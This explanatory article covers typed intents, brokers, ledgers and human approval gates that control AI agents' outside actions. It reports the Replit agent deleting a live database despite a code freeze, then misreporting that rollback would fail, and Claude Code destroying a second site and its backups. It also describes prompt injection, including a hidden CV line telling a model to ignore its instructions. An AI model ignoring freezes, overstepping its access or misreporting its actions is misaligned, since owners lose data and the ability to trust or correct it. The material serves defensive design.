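# Typed intents and human approval gates for the actions of AI agents

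## How an agent's output becomes an outside effect

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run programs, edit files, call online services or act in other ways. A side effect is a change the agent makes outside its own working memory, such as sending an email, deleting a record or deploying a release. Many agents produce side effects through freeform tool calls, in which the model writes a shell command, a program or a loosely specified request, and the surrounding software immediately runs it with the agent's access rights. In an alternative design, the model writes a typed intent, a data record that describes a proposed side effect without performing it. Separate software, called the broker, checks the record and then performs the side effect, refuses it, or holds it at an approval gate until an authorised person accepts it.

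In July 2025, a Replit coding agent wiped a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out. According to Fortune (2025), the loss covered data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. After the deletion, the agent generated a message that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier copy of the data, would not work, but Lemkin tried it and recovered the data.

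Most of this account rests on Lemkin's own social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which the live service depends on. The freeze was only an instruction. "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such tools, Lemkin wrote in a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and he added that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, explains the failure as "the freeze was words; the credentials were real". The slides also give the exact command (a database migration, `npm run db:push`) and attribute the damage partly to a single credential that reached both development and production. Neither press report has those two details, though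 the shared credential fits Masad's statement.

Masad's remedies were automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode. It seems right that none of them is a more strongly worded instruction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that three models permitted most of the dangerous operations even though the prompt required approval.

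### From text to effect

A language model generates text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools and executes the tool calls it generates.

Two jobs make this concrete. In one, a company has an agent prepare an email to 120 customers. In the other, a software team has a coding agent prepare a production deployment, which replaces the version of a program that real users are running. With an ordinary tool call, the email job goes like this:

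1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a list of available tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model generates a response that contains a tool call, which is text giving a tool's name and its arguments. One sample in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for that company's models, has a `send_email` tool with a recipient and a body.
3. The harness parses the text and finds the matching function in its own code.
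4. That function contacts the email provider and presents a credential, typically a secret key that identifies the company's account.
5. The provider delivers the message and returns a status. The harness passes the status back to the model as more text, and the model continues.

Up to the third step, nothing outside has changed. The email is still text that software can inspect, hold or discard. From the fourth step on, the company can reverse the action only if the provider offers a way to undo it, and a delivered email can't be undone. The provider receives a valid key and a well-formed request but not the conversation behind them, so a freeze announced in that conversation doesn't affect what the provider does.

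The deployment follows the same path. The model writes a deploy command, the harness runs it in a shell, the command reads a cloud credential from the machine's configuration, and the hosting service replaces the running program.

*Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), an IETF draft specification still in progress, calls what exists between the model's output and the use of the credential a "Candidate Act". Whether anyone can examine the candidate depends on who runs the loop. Anthropic's own servers run it for tools such as web search and code execution, and the developer usually sees the call only after it has finished, which is too late for a check in the developer's code to stop it.

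### Four forms of output

The model can write prose for a person to act on, such as a draft email or a paragraph recommending a deployment. This has no outside effect unless the person acts. But if a developer writes code to extract a decision from the prose, the code may act on a sentence that was only a remark. Anthropic advises using a tool call for any decision that software would otherwise have to extract this way.

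If the agent acts through **shell or program code**, the model might write a short script that queries the customer database and sends a message to each person in the results. A reviewer who reads the script sees the query but not the 120 addresses, and a slightly wrong query could return 12,000.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a similar real case. Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's coding agent operate Terraform, a tool that builds and dismantles cloud infrastructure according to a description in a file. The agent issued a one-word command, "destroy", and the file determined what it would remove. The file that Grigorev had just uploaded also described a second, established website, so the command removed both sites, along with a database holding 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups.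 Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

There is also a theoretical limit on checking code. McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, a preprint by a single author at the software vendor Mashin, builds on Rice's theorem of 1953. Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as contacting only approved services. A checker for arbitrary programs will therefore miss some bad ones, refuse some good ones, or sometimes fail to reach an answer. A checker for a finite record avoids this problem because it only compares values with rules. McCann concedes that this last point is trivially true. The hard part is building a system in which every effect has to pass through such a record.

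**JSON tool calls that run immediately.** Most current tool calls use JSON, a text format for named fields and values. Ordinary JSON tool calls are already partly structured, so they belong in a different category from shell scripts. OpenAI's function definitions can set the type of each argument, limit an argument to listed values and forbid extra fields, and the company's sample code raises an error if the model names an unknown function.

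Anthropic offers a tool runner that executes tools automatically when Claude calls them. This is convenient, and fine for a weather lookup. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a preprint that audited common agent frameworks, found that they came with controls over which tools an agent has but no authorisation of each call, so an agent with the email tool can email anyone.

A structured call can still contain arbitrary text. Anthropic publishes a standard tool for shell commands, and a call to it is valid JSON with an arbitrary command in one of the fields. OpenAI likewise offers custom tools that accept free text. *Kairos* (2026), another preprint, notes that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tools observes only the actions an agent declares. A declaration such as "run this script" is truthful but omits nearly everything the script does.

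A **brokered typed intent** can look almost identical to a JSON tool call when written out. The differences are in what surrounds it, and much of the writing about them is in 2026 preprints, some by single authors or vendors.

The list of operations is closed, and none of them runs an arbitrary command. Jing's system has one channel for command strings and another for structured intents. A structured intent contains an operation from a fixed vocabulary, full file paths and typed arguments, so the component making the decision never has to interpret shell syntax. The operation would be something like sending a specified message to specified recipients for the email job, or releasing a specified build to a specified environment for the deployment.

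In McCann's scheme, the broker decides whether to allow, deny or escalate an intent and writes the decision to a ledger before performing any effect. If the agent later gives a false account, as Replit's agent did about the rollback, people can compare it with the ledger. The UT Austin slides list the lack of any such independent record among the failures in the Replit case.

Finally, the broker holds the credentials, including the email key, and the agent has no access to them. The agent could still write a script that contacts the email provider, but the provider would reject the request because the script has no key. This is probably the most important thing the design adds, because an agent with its own key could bypass the closed list and the ledger.

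The broker can be simple. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes four workable settings: deny everything, apply rules from a file that the model cannot reach, ask a person and treat silence as refusal, or pass the question to a remote service. A broker cannot determine whether an intent matches what anyone wanted, so a well-formed intent can still list the wrong 120 customers. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) gives the example of a payment that names a recipient an earlier step picked by mistake. The system it describes can detect a later swap of the recipient, but not the original error.

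### Older ideas the design depends on

Computer security had most of the relevant concepts decades before language models. *Least privilege* means each component gets only the access its job requires. A coding agent that prepares a deployment needs to read the source code and run tests, but it does not need a key that can delete the production database. Replit applied this principle after the fact when it separated the two databases.

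*Ambient authority* is permission that a program has merely because of where it runs, without presenting anything specific to the action. McCann gives the example of an agent running in an ordinary Python process, where `requests.post()` can send data to any reachable address and `subprocess.run()` can start any program. All code the model writes there, expected or not, has the same permissions.

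A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its access rights because someone with fewer rights tricked it. In the original example, users of a timesharing computer could tell a compiler where to write its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which only the compiler had the right to write to, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Language models are unusually prone to this because of *prompt injection*, where an agent mistakes text in something it reads for an instruction and follows it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant, and the model complies. In the email job, a customer's reply could contain a hidden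 request for the whole customer list.

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. He recommends limiting what a confused model can do, and cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an agent that reads mail from strangers could not write to 120 customers. A broker narrows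 the effect of prompt injection to operations on the list, but does not cure it, because injected text can still shape an intent.

A *reference monitor* is a component that checks each request before it takes effect. *Kairos* gives the classical conditions: the system invokes it on every channel, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small. *AgentBouncer* (2026) builds one for coding agents at the level of system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system's kernel. It intercepts each call before the kernel executes it, so a denied operation never happens. This catches malicious actions buried inside a script, which a check on the tool call would miss. But as the UT Austin slides point out, a kernel cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one when a program submits it. It also cannot tell that an email is going to the wrong customers, so a monitor at this level complements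 a broker but cannot replace it.

*Complete mediation* requires that every route to an effect pass through the check. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) stresses that this includes every attempt, even those after the first success. If the deployment agent submits its releases to a broker but also has a shell on a machine where someone once saved a cloud key, mediation is incomplete, however good the broker is. The IETF draft lists other ways around the check, including raw web requests, plugins and other agents. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) argues that a ledger cannot reveal an effect that bypassed it. Comparing the ledger with a complete log under someone else's control, such as the hosting company's, can expose the omission afterwards but cannot prevent the bypass.

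*Separation of duties* comes from accounting, where the clerk who enters a payment is not the person who approves it. Jing applies it to agents with a planner that drafts actions, a gate that rules on them, an executor that performs them and an auditor that reviews the ledger. *Agenra* (2026), a preprint on an authorisation language for agents, similarly lets the agent request execution but not change the policy or issue approvals.

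The principle applies imperfectly to agents. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, agents, unlike people, can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If the email agent's approver is a second agent that reads the same customer replies, one hidden line of text could mislead both.

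## What a typed intent contains

The intent below, for the email job, is invented and shows only two of the 120 customers. It is modelled on an intent in the UT Austin slides that publishes a make-up quiz.

```json
{
  "operation": "send_customer_email",
  "target": "mail-account/service-notices",
  "recipients": ["cust-00017", "cust-00042", "..."],
  "content_sha256": "9c4e...",
  "preconditions": {"notice_already_sent": false, "unsubscribed_recipients": 0},
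  "expires_at": "2026-10-14T17:00:00Z",
  "requester": "agent-mailer",
  "idempotency_key": "5d0c7f1e-..."
}
```

The `operation` comes from the closed list and determines which other fields the record must have. The `target` is the account that sends the mail. The agent lists every customer by ID under `recipients`, because a query such as "everyone affected by Tuesday's outage" could return different people by the time the broker ran it. The broker looks up each address itself. An address may change after the review, so in the slides' design, the executing code compares the resolved recipients with the ones the reviewer saw.

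`content_sha256` holds the SHA-256 digest of the subject line and body. Changing even a comma changes the digest. A reviewer can't read the email from its digest, so the approval screen has to show the text itself, and the broker has to compute the digest from exactly that text. The digest doesn't cover images that the email loads from the web when a customer opens it.

The preconditions here are that nobody has already sent this notice and that none of the 120 recipients has unsubscribed. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), a preprint on agents that work from screens and documents, sets stricter preconditions for email: the recipient must be trusted, the user must have intended the body, and any attachment must be allowed by policy. Ordinary tool definitions don't include such conditions.

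The `expires_at` field stops the broker from sending Tuesday's outage notice on Friday. The UT Austin slides put the time limit on the approval instead, but an intent that needs no approval would then never expire, so it seems better to put a limit on both. The broker should fill in `requester` from the agent's login, because a name written by the model doesn't prove who made the request.

The last field prevents duplicate execution. Suppose the broker asks the email provider to send the email and the connection times out. The broker can't tell whether the customers got it, and a retry could send it twice. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), an IETF draft that expired in April 2026, describes a remedy that Stripe and PayPal already use in some form. The client attaches a unique key to the request, and the server stores it. If the key arrives again with the same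 content, the server returns the earlier result without repeating the work. If the first attempt is still running, the server reports a conflict, and if the content has changed, it rejects the request.

This only works if the retry carries the old key and the provider honours it. If the provider takes one message at a time and the connection fails around the 70th message of a mailing, a single key for the whole batch doesn't show where to resume. The broker needs a key for each recipient, which it can derive from the key in the intent.

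The deployment intent has the same skeleton with different contents:

```json
{
  "operation": "deploy_release",
  "target": "shop/production",
  "artifact_sha256": "41b7...",
  "preconditions": {"running_release": "r118", "branch_head": "a83f...", "pending_migrations": 0},
  "rollback_to": "r118",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-14T17:00:00Z",
  "requester": "agent-release",
  "idempotency_key": "b27a90c4-..."
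}
```

An intent to release software has no recipients. Its digest covers the finished build, because a label such as "latest" could point to a different build an hour later. The preconditions describe the system that the release will change: which release is running, whether the newest commit is still the one the team reviewed, and whether a database migration is waiting. The intent can also name a release to go back to, whereas a delivered email can't be undone.

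Neither record describes everything that may follow from it. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an approved database update that succeeds but also leaves a notification nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes inside a controlled boundary and commits them only after comparing them with what the application approved. Across 206 public business tasks, it stopped every incorrect commit the researchers tried and let every clean run through. This works for a database, which can hold changes back until the check finishes, but not for an email that has already been delivered.

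### Four questions about one record

The UT Austin slides separate four questions that a system should ask of an intent. Each has its own kind of failure:

| Question | Rejected email intent | Rejected deployment intent |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a valid form? | The `recipients` field is missing | `expires_at` contains "soon" instead of a time |
| Do the things it names exist? | One ID matches no customer | No stored build has this digest |
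| Does policy permit it? | This agent may write to staff but not to customers | This agent may deploy to test servers but not to production |
| Did a person accept it? | The agent reworded a sentence after the approval | The person accepted a different build |

The answers come from different places: a schema (a machine-readable description of the permitted fields), the company's own databases, the policy rules, and the approval record. A good answer to one question is not evidence about the others. Current models rarely produce malformed records, so a system that checks only form will look very reliable, which makes it easy to overlook the other questions. *ESAA-Security* (2026), a preprint on agent-assisted security audits, notes that schema-constrained output reduces syntax errors but doesn't determine how a system's state should change over several steps.

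### Canonical form

A digest depends on bytes and not on meaning. These two records ask for the same thing:

```
{"operation":"deploy_release","target":"shop/production"}
{ "target": "shop/production", "operation": "deploy_release" }
```

The same intent can be written as JSON in more than one way, and each version has a different SHA-256 digest. Programs often rewrite JSON when they parse, store or forward it, so a broker that compared digests of whatever arrived would reject intents that nobody had altered, and developers would probably switch the check off. To prevent this, every program converts the record to a canonical form, a single agreed way to write it, before computing the digest. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this conversion the first of six steps.

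*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, specifies one such form. A program sorts the field names, removes the whitespace between elements, writes each number in one fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5, and 2e-3 becomes 0.002) and encodes the result as UTF-8. JCS also forbids duplicate field names. This matters for security because, if a record had two `target` fields, the approval screen might read the first and the broker the second, and both would compute the same digest from the same bytes.

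JCS doesn't normalize every difference. It keeps lists in their original order, so the same 120 customers in a different order produce a different digest, and the email operation needs its own rule to sort them. It also leaves the text inside strings unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "e" followed by a combining accent look identical on screen but have different digests. JCS stores numbers with limited precision, so a 17-digit customer ID written as a number could become a neighbouring customer's ID. Rundgren and colleagues therefore recommend strings for long integers.

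### How much one intent should cover

If a person approved the intent "fix the release", the agent could then choose to restart a server, revert a commit or delete a table. The UT Austin slides give a similar example, "fix grades and notify everyone", where the agent determines the targets, values and recipients only during execution. An intent can also be too narrow. If an agent proposed a new configuration file one byte at a time, each intent would be exact, but the reviewer would learn nothing useful from it.

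A sensible unit for an intent is the smallest change whose consequences a person can judge on its own. For the email job, that is the whole mailing. A reviewer can easily see in one record that the list has grown from 120 customers to 12,000, but could miss it when approving customers one at a time. Splitting the mailing into separate intents may also fail in practice. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 dropped its JSON tool calls entirely once a single step required more than about 70 of them. The threshold comes from a handful of synthetic tasks, so the exact number may not mean much, but 120 separate intents is well past it.

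The deployment should have separate intents for the release and any database migration, because the team can roll back the program but may not be able to restore the old data.

Intents that each stay within a limit can also exceed it together. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes two agents with a shared budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, so either proposal fits the budget alone, but both together exceed it. Similarly, a cap of 200 recipients per mailing does little to restrict an agent that can submit ten mailings of 150, unless the broker keeps a running total.

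### Free text inside typed fields

An operation called `run_command` with one text field, `argument`, would be typed in form only, like a shell command wrapped in valid JSON. Any text in that field would satisfy the first of the four questions, but there would be no separate targets to look up, and the policy would have to predict what a shell does with the text.

The same problem can arise in a field that looks like plain data. Suppose the email intent had a `filter` field instead of a recipient list, and the database ran it as SQL. Adding `OR 1=1` to the filter `plan = 'basic'` would then select every customer, not just those on the basic plan. A link in an HTML body can display the company's web address but lead somewhere else. If the company also publishes the notice on its website, a script hidden in the notice could run in visitors' browsers. A `startup_options` field in a deployment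 intent might pass a shell command straight to the server.

The designer has to ask what the receiving system does with each text field. If it only stores or displays the characters, the field is fairly safe. If it interprets them, the designer can usually replace the text with narrower fields, such as a list of plan names in place of SQL, or a fixed HTML template with slots where the broker treats every value as plain characters. The wording of the email can't be narrowed much further, so somebody has to read it. If a customer's AI assistant reads incoming mail, the receiving system interprets even plain prose.

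### From effects as data to agent designs

Functional programmers separated describing an effect from carrying it out long before there were AI agents. A function returns a value that describes an effect, such as "write this line to that file", and another part of the program, a handler, carries it out. Plotkin and Pretnar introduced handlers for algebraic effects in 2009. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026) describes its governance layer as a wrapper in this tradition. Much like a broker, the wrapper runs when a program requests an effect and leaves the underlying handler unchanged.

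*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) stays closer to the original. Its agents write code in Haskell, a functional language, and the code must pass a type check before it runs. If the expected result is an integer, the code can't have any outside effects. A bibliography agent gets just three approved operations. The type checker rejects any program it can't fit to the types, which will include some harmless ones, and so gets around the limit on checking programs without having to determine what every program does.

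Two frameworks for building agents, Synwire (in Rust) and Jido (in Elixir), represent side effects as data and call them "directives". In Synwire's *The Directive/Effect Architecture*, each step of an agent returns its new state and a list of directives. Filters can alter or suppress directives before an executor performs them. Jido's *Directives* describes a similar arrangement. Both documents justify the pattern mainly on grounds of testing and reliability. For example, a test can inspect the list without a fake email server. Unlike a broker that holds the credentials, the pattern doesn't stop a developer's code from calling a service directly.

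How well directives work for control depends on their details. Jido's `Spawn` directive can start any process, and the documentation's example is an email worker. A reviewer would see a request to start a process, which isn't far from `run_command`. Jido also logs and ignores directive types it doesn't recognise, so an effect can fail to happen without stopping the agent. Synwire relies on the Rust compiler to flag any built-in directive that the code doesn't handle. But its filters can alter a directive, so a person would have to approve it after the last filter.

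The other ancestor is event sourcing, in which a program stores every change in an append-only log and computes the current state by replaying it, much as a bank can compute a balance from transactions. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies this design to coding agents. The agent may produce only two kinds of record, a result with proposed file changes or an issue report. A deterministic program, the orchestrator, checks the record against a schema and the rules for that type of task. It then writes the files, appends to the log and recomputes the project's state. To verify the state, it replays the log and compares digests. ESAA's canonical form is close to JCS but ends with a line break, so the two would give different digests for the same record.

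ESAA's published schema shows how much freedom typed fields can leave. Each proposed change has a `path` and a `patch`. The patch can be any text, including any program. The path must begin with `src/` or `.roadmap/`, but `src/../secrets` meets that requirement and leads outside `src/`, and `.roadmap/` is where ESAA keeps its log and its rules. The schema alone would therefore accept a proposal to rewrite the log. The orchestrator's other rules may well catch this, but the two case studies don't show whether they would, because the orchestrator rejected nothing in either.

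dos Santos Filho reads the absence of rejections as a sign that the format keeps agents within the protocol. That seems fair for form, but it says little about how the system handles a bad intent. The larger case study, a clinical dashboard with four different models at work, had finished 31 of its 50 tasks. Its log used five types of event where the first study had 15, and readers had to infer file writes from the sequence of events. This is an odd saving in a design whose purpose is to record effects.

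Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, is named after Redux, a library that keeps web pages consistent by sending every change through one place. Each agent sees only its own part of the state and proposes typed actions to a meta-agent. The meta-agent decides using a fixed checklist, not a language model. It computes the state an action would produce, tests that state against rules that must always hold, and logs one entry per decision.

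One of Sterling's cases is billing for drug tests in Arizona. After 90 days of abstinence, the state's AHCCCS programme covers three detailed tests in 90 days, but after a relapse it covers one per week. If a patient has a clean detailed test on 23 March and a positive quick test on 26 March, the follow-up detailed test isn't covered. A billing agent with the old record would treat it as covered, but a component that sees both the laboratory and billing data can catch the mistake.

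Sterling offers a proof that the rules always hold, in an appendix that Sterling says is about 90% LLM-generated. The central argument is simple enough to follow without the appendix. It is that only one component can change the state, and that component checks every change first. The link to the outside world is weaker, because the rules apply to the system's own record, and the proof explicitly does not cover whether that record is faithful to outside events.

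### What typing costs

The best evidence on flexibility counts against typed interfaces. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh et al., 2026) compared agents given a catalogue of typed tools with agents given only a shell, using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On tasks from a simulated software company, the shell scored 67–69% and the typed tools about 45%. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, the shell led by five to seven points. The shell also used 19–72% fewer tokens.

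These typed tools ran immediately, so the study measured the loss from using a typed interface, not from adding a broker. Agents that had both the shell and the tools did about as well as those with the shell alone, which suggests that the loss comes from taking the shell away. An agent might avoid much of it by keeping an isolated shell for reading, calculating and drafting, and submitting intents only for outside effects. Mak and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, since their shell could also perform those effects.

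Results also vary with the model. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Nemotron-3 550B did slightly better on a standard set of software repairs with only a shell than with the full set of tools, at about half the cost. A Mistral model did 23% better with the full set, and about a third of its shell-only runs ended with no files edited. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) found that structured actions for reading and editing code made most models more efficient.

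As a compromise, the model can write a script that reaches the outside only through typed functions. Patel and colleagues found that this matched or beat ordinary JSON calls for 11 of 14 models. If each function submitted an intent, the agent could use loops while every effect still went through the broker. But Mak and colleagues found that such scripts still scored below the plain shell, and they recommend the scripts mainly where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue.

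The records themselves add little overhead, which dos Santos Filho estimates at 200–500 extra tokens per model call and under a second of delay per event. Maintaining the list is probably the larger burden. Mak and colleagues had to build 60 typed tools to cover 174 tasks, and in a brokered system every operation also needs existence checks, policy rules and code to perform it. ESAA's schema accepts only one version number, so any revision requires updating the agents and the orchestrator together.

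A small software project that adopted ESAA's approach reported its difficulties in *Intention/Effect Split via llm.request / llm.response Events* (2026). The link between a request and its result was an ordinary string, so a typo could break it silently. Requests piled up in the log if nobody connected the component that carries them out. Commercial agents don't share a runtime that accepts intents, so *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) works from their logs instead. This preserves a history but comes too late to stop any action.

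The list of intent types will also always be incomplete. Synwire deliberately accepts the limits of a fixed vocabulary in exchange for an auditable contract, and offers a `Custom` directive for everything else. A custom type extends the list properly if it has its own narrow fields. If it has only one text field, it is no more specific than `run_command`, but a team with a deadline may find that version much quicker to write.

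## What the broker does with an intent

Suppose the email agent submits its intent, which names 120 customers and contains the digest of an outage notice. Suppose also that company policy requires a person to accept any mailing to more than 50 customers. The broker handles the intent in eight steps:

1. It parses the record against the schema for `send_customer_email`, converts it to canonical form and computes its digest. A record with a missing or malformed field goes no further.
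2. It looks up everything the record names: the mail account, the 120 customers and the stored text that matches the content digest.
3. It evaluates the policy and reaches a verdict of allow, deny or escalate. With 120 recipients, the verdict is escalate.
4. It writes the intent, the verdict and the rules it applied to the ledger.
5. It holds the escalated intent until an authorised person accepts or rejects it, or until it expires. An allowed intent skips this step, and a denied one stops here.
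6. It checks the preconditions, the expiry time and the policy again.
7. It takes the email provider's key from its own store and sends the messages.
8. It writes a receipt that links the provider's message IDs to the intent's digest.

The broker handles a deployment the same way, but uses a stored build instead of the text and the hosting service's credential instead of the email key.

The broker writes the verdict to the ledger before it contacts the provider. If it then crashes, the ledger shows a permitted intent with no receipt, and an operator knows to investigate. If the broker wrote to the ledger only afterwards, a crash could leave 120 delivered emails with no entry. The order is easy to get wrong. *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* (Haryanto, 2026), a position paper without an implementation, states that the checking component records each decision before acting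 on it, but its pseudocode puts the log entry after the line that releases the action.

Step 6 rechecks the preconditions because the facts can change while an intent waits. If one customer unsubscribes during the two hours before someone approves the mailing, a precondition no longer holds, and the agent has to submit a new intent for the other 119. Haryanto has a similar rule, "no stale execution", under which an action loses its permission when the evidence behind it changes. The facts can still change in the short gap between the recheck and the effect. A hosting service could prevent this by accepting a conditional request, such as "release this build only if r118 is still running", but an email provider can't if it doesn't hold the company's unsubscribe list.

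The checks can also fail, for instance if the policy database is down. *Faramesh* (2026), a preprint on controlling agents at the point of execution, lists refusing to act during a partial failure among the properties that current agent systems lack. Strands Agents, a toolkit that can check tool calls before they run, lets developers choose whether a crashed check stops the whole run, denies the action, or lets it proceed as if the check had passed. Its *Interventions* documentation recommends proceeding for non-critical checks such as logging. That is reasonable for ordinary diagnostics, but a broker that can't write to its ledger should refuse to act.

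The language model that wrote the intent has no part in any of these steps. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a chapter of the AI verification standard from the security organisation OWASP, has the compatible objective that agents execute only authorised, intended and bounded actions. The controls it calls for include explicit authorisation, tamper-evident audit and "intent/constraint gates". A second model could still help with the verdict. Haryanto proposes applying fixed rules first, then using a model to look for harm the rules missed. This model can change an allow to an escalation or a denial, but it can't overrule a denial.

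### McCann's formal model

McCann describes a similar process mathematically. An intent is a finite value with four parts:

`i = (action, target, params, context)`

In the email job, the action is `send_customer_email`, the target is the mail account, the params include the recipients and the content digest, and the context includes the requester. A decision function `G` takes the policy `P`, the intent `i` and the current circumstances `c`, and returns a decision `d` and a record `r`:

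`G(P, i, c) = (d, r)`, where `d` is allow, deny or escalate

The record holds the intent, the decision, the policy applied, the context and a hash that ties it to the previous record. A program can request an effect only through a construct called `ask`, which three rules govern:

| Decision | Added to the ledger | Effect | What the program gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | `r` | The runtime performs it | The result |
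| Deny | `r` | None | A denial |
| Escalate | `r` | None yet | Nothing, because it is suspended |

The policy is a finite set of rules, each of which must finish and return true or false for every possible input. The circumstances must also be finite and recordable, so a rule can't wait indefinitely for an outside service. `G` runs each rule once and combines the answers in a fixed way, for example by denying the intent if any rule denies it, so `G` always reaches a decision.

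Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because `G` never has to predict a program's behaviour. A rule can count the recipients in one intent, though it can't determine whether a script will ever email more than 200 people. However, a rule can use only the record and the recorded circumstances, so it can't decide whether customers will find the notice confusing.

McCann proves four main theorems about these rules:

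- *Mediation soundness*: if a step performs an effect, then `G` allowed that intent and the record is in the ledger.
- *Ledger completeness*: every `ask` adds exactly one record, whatever the decision.
- *Non-bypass*: no effect happens except through the allow rule.
- *Policy decidability*: `G` always finishes.

The proofs are short because the operation that performs an effect appears only in the allow rule. The theorems hold only if there is no other way to perform an effect. In McCann's language, the rest of the program can't perform input or output, so `ask` is the only way. If an agent runs in ordinary Python and can find an email key on disk, the theorems don't cover what it does with that key.

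Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified these theorems and several hundred supporting ones. McCann also compared the working software with the verified version on more than 70,000 random inputs. An early run exposed a bug, a mismatch in how the two classified permissions, but the final comparison found no disagreements. The guarantee still relies on the virtual machine, the operating system and the code that connects them to the verified part.

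The published rules leave out two things a working broker needs. They have no rule for resuming a suspended intent after a person approves it. Only the allow rule can produce an effect, so the approved intent presumably has to go through `G` again with the approval added to its circumstances, which would amount to the recheck in step 6. The record also has no field for the result, so ledger completeness guarantees an entry for every decision but not a receipt for every effect.

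### Speed, and a simulated refund agent

McCann, who works for the vendor Mashin, measured a median overhead of 535 microseconds per intent on an Apple laptop chip. Writing to the ledger took nearly all of that time, while evaluating 20 policy rules took about one microsecond. The figures are approximate, since the ledger write had a median of 560 microseconds when measured alone, which is more than the median for the whole process.

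McCann puts the overhead at under 5% of the time an agent's operations take. This doesn't hold for the fastest operations, because the paper's own range for database queries starts at one millisecond. For an email or a deployment, the delay is negligible. More importantly, the test database didn't force each record onto the disk immediately. A power cut could therefore erase the latest entries after their effects had happened, and a broker that prevented this would be slower.

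McCann also built a refund agent and gave it 200 simulated customer requests. It produced 847 intents, of which the system allowed 423, denied 312 and escalated 112. The denials were for refunds over the limit and for access to customer records the agent wasn't entitled to see. McCann then replayed the same intents under a policy that raised the refund limit from $500 to $1,000, and 89 of the 312 denials became approvals.

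Replay lets a company see what a rule change would do without issuing any refunds. But it only recalculates verdicts on old intents. It can't show what the agent might have done next if its request had been approved the first time. The simulation also didn't measure whether the verdicts were right. The 89 refunds might have been overdue payments to honest customers, or the lower limit might have been stopping fraud.

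### Two other designs

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a gate with four variables, each under the control of a different party:

| Variable | What it determines | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tools the agent may use | The policy |
| Intent | The highest level of impact allowed for this task | Whoever starts the task |
| Impact | How serious this call is: 0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting | The tool's author |
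| Clearance | Whether the call may touch this particular resource | An outside service |

"Intent" here is a number from 0 to 2 rather than a record. A call goes ahead if the tool is in scope, its impact exceeds neither the task's ceiling nor any separate cap on that tool, and the clearance service approves the call. If the service doesn't respond, the gate refuses the call. In the preprint's example, a user asks the agent to delete a file during a task with a ceiling of 1. Deletion has an impact of 2, so the gate blocks the call despite the request.

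The separation limits how much damage one compromised party can do. If a tool's author labels a deletion as a read, the ceiling no longer catches it, but scope and clearance still apply. The impact numbers are coarse, though, since an email to 120 customers and one to 12,000 both count as writes. Only the clearance service, or a tool whose impact depends on its arguments, could tell them apart.

Guerin and Guerin also hide the gate's decisions from the model by making a blocked call look like any other failure, so that a manipulated model can't learn the policy by trial and error. Strands Agents instead gives the model the reason for a denial, which lets an honest agent correct its request. KAIJU's planner responds to a failure by trying different arguments or another tool. The gate checks those attempts too, but it seems wasteful to have an agent look for a workaround when it hasn't been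 told that the call was refused.

The tests don't measure how well the gate works. On 40 queries, KAIJU's fastest mode averaged 9.5 seconds for complex questions, against 28.9 for an ordinary tool-calling loop, and was slightly slower on simple ones. On 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, another mode answered 15.7% correctly and the ordinary loop 12.6%. Both systems used the same gate, so these differences come from how KAIJU schedules its work. Guerin and Guerin report no attacks on the gate, and acknowledge that its safety properties depend on a correct implementation, which nobody has formally verified.

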